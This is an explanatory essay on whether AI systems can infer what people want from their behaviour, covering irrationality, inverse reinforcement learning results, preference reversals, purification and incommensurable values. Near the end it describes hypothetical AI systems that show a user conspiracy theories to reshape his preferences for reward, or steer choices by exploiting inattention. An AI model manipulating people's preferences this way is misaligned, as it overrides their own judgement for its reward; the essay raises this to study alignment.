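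People also often assume that easy choices show what someone wants better than hard ones do. Suppose a borrower always takes the cheaper of two loans when each has a single price, but often takes the more expensive one when the fees are complicated. We would say that the borrower wants to save money and is confused by the fees. Someone who trusted the hard choices more would say that the borrower likes complicated loans and is confused by the simple ones. We find the second account absurd, but both fit the borrower's choices.

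### Looking inside, and asking

The theorem assumes that we know only what a person would do, so we might do better by examining how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will win because he seems confident. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

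Looking inside Alice's brain could settle what she wants. If it computes her chance of winning from the cards and she calls when that chance is above half, she wants the money. If it computes the chance from Bob's manner and she calls when it is below half, she wants him to win. But brain cells aren't labelled, so we would first have to know that a certain pattern of activity stands for "my chance of winning" rather than, say, "Bob's chance of winning". The recordings of monkeys choosing between juices raise the same problem, because cells that seem to track value may be tracking excitement.

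Even a labelled mechanism may not be enough to separate wants from mistakes. In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent is programmed only to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing a second button. Perhaps it always wanted to press the first button and the switch works like forced brain surgery, or it always wanted to press the second and the switch frees it from a constraint, or the switch changes what it enjoys. Each account fits, even though we know everything about how the agent works. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement raises the same question.

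People's models of themselves could provide further evidence. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* considers someone whose valuations depend on a random number, but who leaves the number out when predicting their own future choices. It could be reasonable to call the number's influence a bias, since the person doesn't know about it. But that is again a normative assumption, and we wouldn't always accept it. Many people don't know how much they care about status, but we don't usually conclude that they care about it by mistake.

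Asking a person what they want adds nothing to Christiano's table, which already includes everything they would say in answer to any question. Asking helps only if we assume that some of these answers are more trustworthy than the person's other behaviour. *Normative assumptions* treats "stated regret is accurate" as one such assumption, and points out that people lie, leave things out and have biased opinions about themselves. To detect the lies and biases, we'd first need to decide what counts as a lie or a bias.

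Testimony is still very useful in practice. If the cake eater calmly says on several occasions that they love cake, hardly anyone would take seriously the theory that they hate it and always say the opposite of what they believe.

### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could also assume that people are roughly rational and let the data show where they fall short. This rules out the anti-rational cake hater and the automaton, but not the remaining degenerate pair, in which the person wants to do exactly what they do. That pair makes the person perfectly rational, so an observer who selected only for rationality would always choose it. The observer therefore also has to limit what the reward function can contain.

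*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of this approach on simulated people. Each had to navigate a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, and only one of them foresaw being tempted. One looked just a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident. A second version of each also made random errors, which brought the total to twelve.

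A neural network modelled the unknown planner. In one version, the researchers trained it on 7,000 examples with the rewards revealed, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second version, they revealed no rewards. They trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of biased behaviour. Both versions assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table averages the published scores over each group of six simulated people.

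| Method | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% |
| The same, without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Ignore biases but use an exact planning algorithm | 96% | 48% |

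Without the near-perfect start, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. Shah told Daniel Filan in an interview that the planner and the rewards together still produced the right behaviour, but the rewards alone were close to arbitrary. The impossibility result therefore matters in practice, at least for a method that makes too few assumptions.

When the simulated people made no random errors, learning their biases worked no better than assuming they planned perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because anyone who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, however poor their route. Learning the biases helped mainly because it worked for people both with and without random errors, while each fixed assumption did badly on one of those groups.

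Shah and colleagues concluded that they lost far more by using a network instead of an exact algorithm than they gained by learning the planner. When the person planned perfectly, the exact algorithm scored 98% and the networks 86–87%. Their conclusion holds for people who make no random errors, but for people who do, the exact algorithm did far worse than either way of learning the planner.

The rewards in this experiment depended only on which square someone was in, not on which move they made. This ruled out the remaining degenerate solution, in which the network rewards a person for each step they happen to take. The other main assumption was less controlled. The researchers started from a perfect planner, which Shah told Filan was just the first idea that had come to mind. How far the planner then moved from perfection depended on settings such as how long they trained it, so these settings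 partly determined how much of a person's behaviour would count as a mistake.

Revealing some of the rewards avoids that problem, but we have to know what people want in those cases, as economists sometimes do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting. If we know the rewards, though, we can learn about the beliefs, as with a tennis server who wants to win the game. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. This holds for someone who maximises expected utility, but not for someone who weights probabilities as prospect theory describes.

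A bias we already know about can also help. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away no matter which prize is larger, but an overoptimistic one heads for the larger prize and so reveals which it is.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any assumptions we make about people will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much of the error in a model of behaviour we have to remove before we can trust the rewards we infer. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives some discouraging answers.

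The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all possible policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Using the wrong beta in the Boltzmann formula causes no error on this scale, since it changes only the size of the inferred rewards. But using the wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, can cause an error of about 0.5, and so can a slightly wrong belief about what a person's actions lead to.

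A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose someone values a reward tomorrow at 0.990 times the same reward today, and we assume 0.991. They accept a plan that costs 2,000 units today, and we can tell from their behaviour that it leaves them 1 unit better off. The plan must therefore be worth $2001/0.990$, or about 2,021.2 units, tomorrow. With our slightly wrong discount factor, we infer $2001/0.991$, or about 2,019.2. We are wrong by only 0.1%. But if an assistant later takes our figure and applies the correct discount factor, it gets

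$$0.990\times2019.2-2000\approx-1,$$

and turns down a plan that the person wanted. The plan's cost and benefit nearly cancel, so an error that is tiny compared with either can be larger than the difference between them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make the error in the inferred rewards nearly 1, the maximum. Suppose one commuter takes the bridge on 50.1% of days and another on 49.9%. They behave almost identically, but under the Boltzmann formula they prefer different routes. Confusing them does little harm if both are nearly indifferent. But we can't tell a weak preference from a strong one that the person acts on unreliably, which is why Skalse and Abate's scale ignores the size of preferences.

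Hong and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object that Hong's team measured error as the plain difference between the true and inferred rewards. By that measure, a reward function with tiny values is close to its own negative, although the two reward opposite behaviour. They add that nobody has shown one of the conditions in Hong's theorem to hold in ordinary circumstances, and that another usually fails.

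These theorems show that large errors can happen, but not that they are common, and Hong's team did not find them in simulations of ordinary biases. Skalse and Abate accept that a less strict measure or a probabilistic definition might give weaker guarantees in more cases. Limiting which reward functions we consider could also prevent some errors, but we would have to be sure that the true one was still among them.

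### People who are still learning, and language models

Some recent work makes more realistic assumptions about how people fall short of optimal choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like and compares two assumptions about how they learn.

If we assume only that a person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which option is best for them but can't reliably learn how much they value the others. A café customer who ends up always ordering coffee may dislike tea or may enjoy it almost as much, so the observer can't tell whether tea would be a good substitute if the café ran out of coffee.

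The second assumption is that the customer's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern as the customer learns how much they like each drink. If 67% of orders are for coffee, 24% for tea and 9% for water, and beta is 1, then the customer values coffee about one unit more than tea, and tea about one unit more than water. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the customer's does. The customer's continuing mistakes provide the extra information only because the observer knows beta and has assumed what kind of mistakes the customer makes.

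Language models offer another kind of test, because researchers can tell them which preferences to follow. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) estimated preferences and decision errors together for three models as they played games that required balancing their own earnings against a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. A model may contribute little to a common fund because it gives no weight to its partner's earnings, or because it gives them weight but fails to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore allowed for short-sighted planning, discounting, repetition and random errors, and assumed at the outset that large departures from rationality were unlikely. They also told each model how its partner would play, which removed another unknown.

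Estimating everything together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. When Abels and colleagues instructed the models to hold particular priorities, the estimates followed the instructions fairly closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. But when a model was told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.98 out of 1 in one game and 0.42 in another, which involved sharing a limited resource. The models may have followed the instruction less well in that game, or the method may have gone wrong because conserving the resource could also raise a model's earnings, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart. We can't be sure which, because we don't know whether the models actually adopted the priorities they were given.

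Without such instructions, the models seemed to have different preferences in different settings. In standard psychology and economics tasks for measuring preferences, their choices gave about equal weight to their partner's earnings and their own, but in the games they gave almost all the weight to their own. Fitting preferences and errors together did not produce one set of preferences that explained their choices in both settings.

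### What can be done in practice

However much of someone's behaviour we observe, we cannot work out what they want without assuming something about how they go wrong, and a preference for simple explanations is unlikely to supply that assumption. A friend or a doctor faces this limit as much as a machine does. But it only rules out certainty from observation alone, which hardly anyone needs. The designers of a navigation app can safely assume that drivers want to reach the address they typed in, and a chess tutor can safely assume that the pupil is trying to win. These assumptions come from people's general knowledge of one another. They work well because almost everyone accepts them and because mistakes about them soon become obvious.

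Separating wants from mistakes is harder when reasonable assumptions lead to different answers. A machine that helps someone decide whether to leave a secure job has to distinguish prudence from fear in their hesitation. Their past choices will probably fit both explanations, and friends who know them well may disagree. More data about the person may help, but only if the machine can tell which of their choices reflect what they want.

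A machine can sometimes help without settling the question. orthonormal (2017), in *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, suggests testing methods on an imaginary agent that ranks outcomes in three different ways. If two of the three rankings favour the same action over all the others, the agent takes it, and otherwise it chooses at random. Suppose its rankings of three cities are Lisbon, Malmö, Naples; Malmö, Naples, Lisbon; and Naples, Lisbon, Malmö. Offered two cities at a time, it makes the same circular choices as Karl did with the travel agent, so no single ranking fits them. But if all three rankings put Leeds last, a good method should at least avoid sending the agent to Leeds when another city is available. It is much less clear what the method should do about the other three cities.

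## Whether there is a settled preference to find

Inferring what someone wants seems to require that they want something definite before anyone asks. Karl may choose holidays erratically, but if he has a ranking of cities in his head, we can at least try to find it. Many psychologists think people often have no such ranking, and instead construct a preference when they have to choose or name a price, with a result that depends partly on how the question is asked.

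### Different questions, different answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, gave 261 male students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, described in Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet had a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, an average of $3.85. The long shot had a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50, an average of about $3.93. The students chose one bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately. Someone with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But in the first of three experiments, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Only 29 ever chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet, so random slips cannot explain the pattern.

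Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with one student, who could choose between a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, with a small loss otherwise, and an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He chose the safer bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. If he acted on these answers, a trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and his choices, he said he was.

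Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, so the prize strongly influences the price. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports finding the reversals again in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

Perhaps the students did have settled preferences, and asking for prices distorted their answers. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that about two thirds of reversals occurred because people set too high a price on the long shot. But we would need a reason to trust choices more than prices, and choices also change with the wording. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain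 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes but were told that 400 people would die under the first, and only 22% chose it.

How people come by an object can matter as much as the wording. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

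People can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps, and the researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. Some people praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

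Few people have much at stake in a choice between two photographs, but the group later got similar results with jams and teas in a supermarket. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half the swaps. They may still have preferred one jam when they tasted it, so the experiments are better evidence that people invent reasons for their choices than that they have no preferences. But if people invent reasons, their explanation of a choice is weaker evidence of what they want.

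### Preferences that settle with practice

Most people have little experience of pricing gambles or selling mugs. The economist Charles Plott had tried with David Grether to explain away preference reversals, but found that they persisted. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. This fits the London commuters who found a better route during the strike and kept to it.

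John List (2003) used a sports card show to test whether experience makes a difference. He gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If they didn't care which one they started with, about half should have swapped. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only 23% of other visitors did. This supports Plott, although people who get attached to their cards may be less likely to become dealers.

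Choices can also become consistent without people discovering a preference they already had. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. Their valuations were sensible relative to one another but depended on an arbitrary number. Some later attempts to repeat the experiment found much weaker effects.

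People may also take such a number from a market. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the previous round's price. So experience in a market can bring people's bids closer to the market price whether or not it teaches them what they want.

Plott's hypothesis is most plausible for things people choose often and experience soon afterwards, such as coffee. Few people get enough practice at choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, and making such a choice once may change what they want the next time.

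### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose helping people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification.

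One version starts from prospect theory. The economist Han Bleichrodt and colleagues suggested that a doctor treating an unconscious patient could fit prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about risky treatments, then remove the probability weights and the loss aversion. We can do the same for the person who turned down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, the gamble was worth about −32. Without the weights and the loss aversion, it is worth

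$$0.5\times 62.6-0.5\times 57.5\approx 2.5,$$

so the purified person accepts it. If the refusal was a preference and not a miscalculation, we have replaced it with one that suits the theory.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't settle which is better, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and we would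 learn nothing about Joe from it.

Defenders might identify the inner agent with System 2, psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. The two-system theory does not imply that reflection alone could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

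This is a good objection to assuming that such preferences always exist, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who buys electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff has made a mistake, because they are paying more for the same electricity. Cake and fruit can't be ranked objectively in this way.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purification could then mean making someone's attitudes coherent, without the doubtful assumption that a hidden reasoner already holds the coherent ones. But there is often more than one way to make attitudes coherent. A student who values a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling could revise either figure.

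### Judging from informed choices

The economist Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" are fictions, but thinks we can still learn what is good for people from their choices. He distinguishes what people want for its own sake from their judgements about how to get it. His example is Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers that the yellow box contains bananas, but it contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her choice of box is mistaken, and we can show this without questioning her taste in fruit.

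Bernheim would first discard choices like this one, in which people misunderstood what they would get. The remaining choices may still conflict, and he doesn't try to reconcile them. He counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how we ask, then owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. Buying it for $2 would make them better off and buying it for $6 would make them worse off, but we can't tell whether they would gain or lose by buying it for $4.

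The method doesn't require an inner agent, and it would correct the commuter's mistake about the bridge. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so many comparisons unresolved. But for some decisions, such as whether to provide something cheap, a range of values may be enough. The method is least useful where framing has the largest effect. In the mug experiment, for example, everyone knew what a mug was, so there is no misunderstanding to correct and the range stays wide.

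Researchers also have to decide what counts as a misunderstanding. A hungry person who orders an unhealthy snack for next week may know all the relevant facts and merely feel one of them more strongly. *Behavioral welfare economics* suggests starting with a presumption in favour of people's own choices, which we can drop given good evidence that a choice harms their welfare. That is sensible for policy, but it requires a way to judge welfare independently of the choice.

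### Values without a common scale

Even someone who is never affected by framing may lack a complete ranking. Karl couldn't rank a week in Lisbon against a week with his sister in Leeds, and an extra £20 for Lisbon didn't settle it. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the same reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument, about a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, neither of which tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea may be clearly better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. If the first two cups were equally good, the more fragrant tea would be better than both.

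One objection is that one of the drinks is better but you can't tell which. Chang replies that if the question is which tastes better to you, it is hard to see what you could be missing. Other philosophers think "better" is vague here. Chang concludes that the drinks are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

The argument causes trouble for the Boltzmann formula. Suppose Karl chooses Lisbon over Leeds half the time, and Lisbon plus £20 over Lisbon alone 99% of the time. The formula then gives Lisbon and Leeds the same value, and makes the £20 worth $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, when beta is 1. The probability that he takes Lisbon plus £20 over Leeds should therefore be

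$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4.6}}\approx 99\%.$$

We would expect something much closer to half. His choices therefore don't fit fixed values with independent errors, but he may still have a complete ranking at every moment. If his enthusiasm for Lisbon varies from day to day, it affects both Lisbon trips equally. The £20 then decides the choice between them, but seldom the choice between Lisbon and Leeds. To tell changing moods from a gap in his ranking, we would have to ask him.

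Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such gaps arise because people derive their preferences from reasons and values. Their example is someone deciding whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling such decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates each option by several standards, then combines the evaluations as far as they can, and finally acts on the result, which may leave some options unranked. One number per option may be enough for buying groceries, where most people are willing to trade quality against cost, but it is less likely to be enough for emigration.

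A vector-valued model keeps a separate score for each value. Suppose Karl scores Lisbon 8 for enjoyment and 2 for family, and Leeds the reverse. If he gives family a weight of $w$ and enjoyment a weight of $1-w$, Lisbon is worth $8-6w$ and Leeds $2+6w$. Any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable to him.

| Trip | Enjoyment | Family | Total if $w=0.4$ | Total if $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
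| Lisbon plus £20 | 8.2 | 2 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Leeds | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| A conference in Hull | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model leaves Lisbon and Leeds unranked, even with the £20, but rules out Hull. An assistant using this model could tell when to ask Karl instead of booking a trip. An assistant using a single utility function would book whichever trip scored slightly higher.

This removes the need to assume that every pair of options has a ranking, but it solves little else. Someone still has to decide which values to include and how to score them. The extra numbers make it harder to infer from Karl's choices what he wants, and we still need assumptions to separate his wants from his mistakes. The model also doesn't predict which trip he will take when neither is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many values aren't simple features that a model can score. To judge whether an action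 was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do.

AI researchers seldom discuss these questions, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, for which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility. The sample will contain many papers about preferences, because it was drawn from work that cited four well-known papers, three of them about training on human feedback. The readers agreed with each other about 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed.

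Smart and colleagues prefer to start from anthropology, which studies what people value within a particular society. They cite David Graeber's idea that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. His idea might help an assistant understand why a visit to Leeds matters to Karl, but Smart and colleagues do not turn it into a method for working out what to book.

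### When the helper changes what people want

An assistant that waits for Karl to make up his mind may also influence what he decides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that can change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he scores zero.

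Suppose the system makes ten decisions and scores each by what Bob wants at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives a total of $-100+9\times100=800$, so the system will convert him. Other ways of counting his preferences give different results.

| Whose preferences count | Score for always showing conspiracy theories | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | Converts him |
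| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | Leaves him alone |

Counting only Bob's initial preferences seems best here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would keep him one, and would even convert him back if he changed his mind. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

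Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction, so in Bob's case the system does nothing. Making the system short-sighted isn't a reliable solution either, because some harmful influence, such as clickbait, brings immediate reward.

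We cannot tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. A child who hates piano practice may come to love it because of a good teacher, and we could describe this with the same figures as Bob's conversion. Most of us approve of the teacher because of how the child changed and what the child gained. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in people managing to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

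### Managing people and talking to them

Some people object to modelling people as approximate optimisers because it treats them like robots. The philosopher Peter Strawson described the difference this might make in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We normally engage with other people as participants. We argue with them, resent it when they treat us badly, and feel grateful when they are kind. We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see someone as "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

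In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. An assistant with the objective attitude would treat both requests as evidence about her reward function and calculate what would satisfy her most. A friend would treat the first request as something Alice had asked of them, and might remind her of it and ask whether she had changed her mind. Even if the assistant correctly predicted how satisfied she would be, Alice could reasonably complain that it had not listened to her.

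But the friend has to interpret Alice too. To tell whether she has changed her mind or is just tired and hungry, the friend needs some view of what she believes, what she wants and where she tends to go wrong. Strawson accepted that we can sometimes take the objective attitude towards anyone, for instance to make policy or to get relief from the strain of being involved. So modelling Alice is not wrong in itself, but it could become wrong if the assistant used the model to bypass her judgement.

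The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch draw a similar distinction between rational persuasion and "shaping", which means using flaws in people's decision-making to steer their choices. Infante and colleagues object that this again assumes an inner agent, whose will the shaping bypasses. We can avoid that assumption by looking at what the helper does. If an assistant tells Alice why it suggests a salad, she can question the reason, whereas listing the salad first because she rarely scrolls down relies on her not noticing. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since any list has to put something first.

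Asking and arguing can also reveal what someone wants, including things that observation would miss. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, once violated it by saying he preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
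| 1 | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes. On the other tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4. Savage decided that he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4 after all. He thought he had corrected an error, but he may equally have formed a new preference because he wanted to be consistent. Slovic and Tversky later showed students written arguments for and against Savage's reasoning, and most still gave answers that violated the theory.

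An argument can therefore change a preference as well as reveal one, and an assistant that argues well could persuade people to want almost anything. But people can reply, and their replies show the assistant where it has misunderstood them. If Karl says he can't decide between Lisbon and Leeds, the assistant might ask when he last saw his sister. He may realise he misses her, or he may say she is visiting next month anyway.
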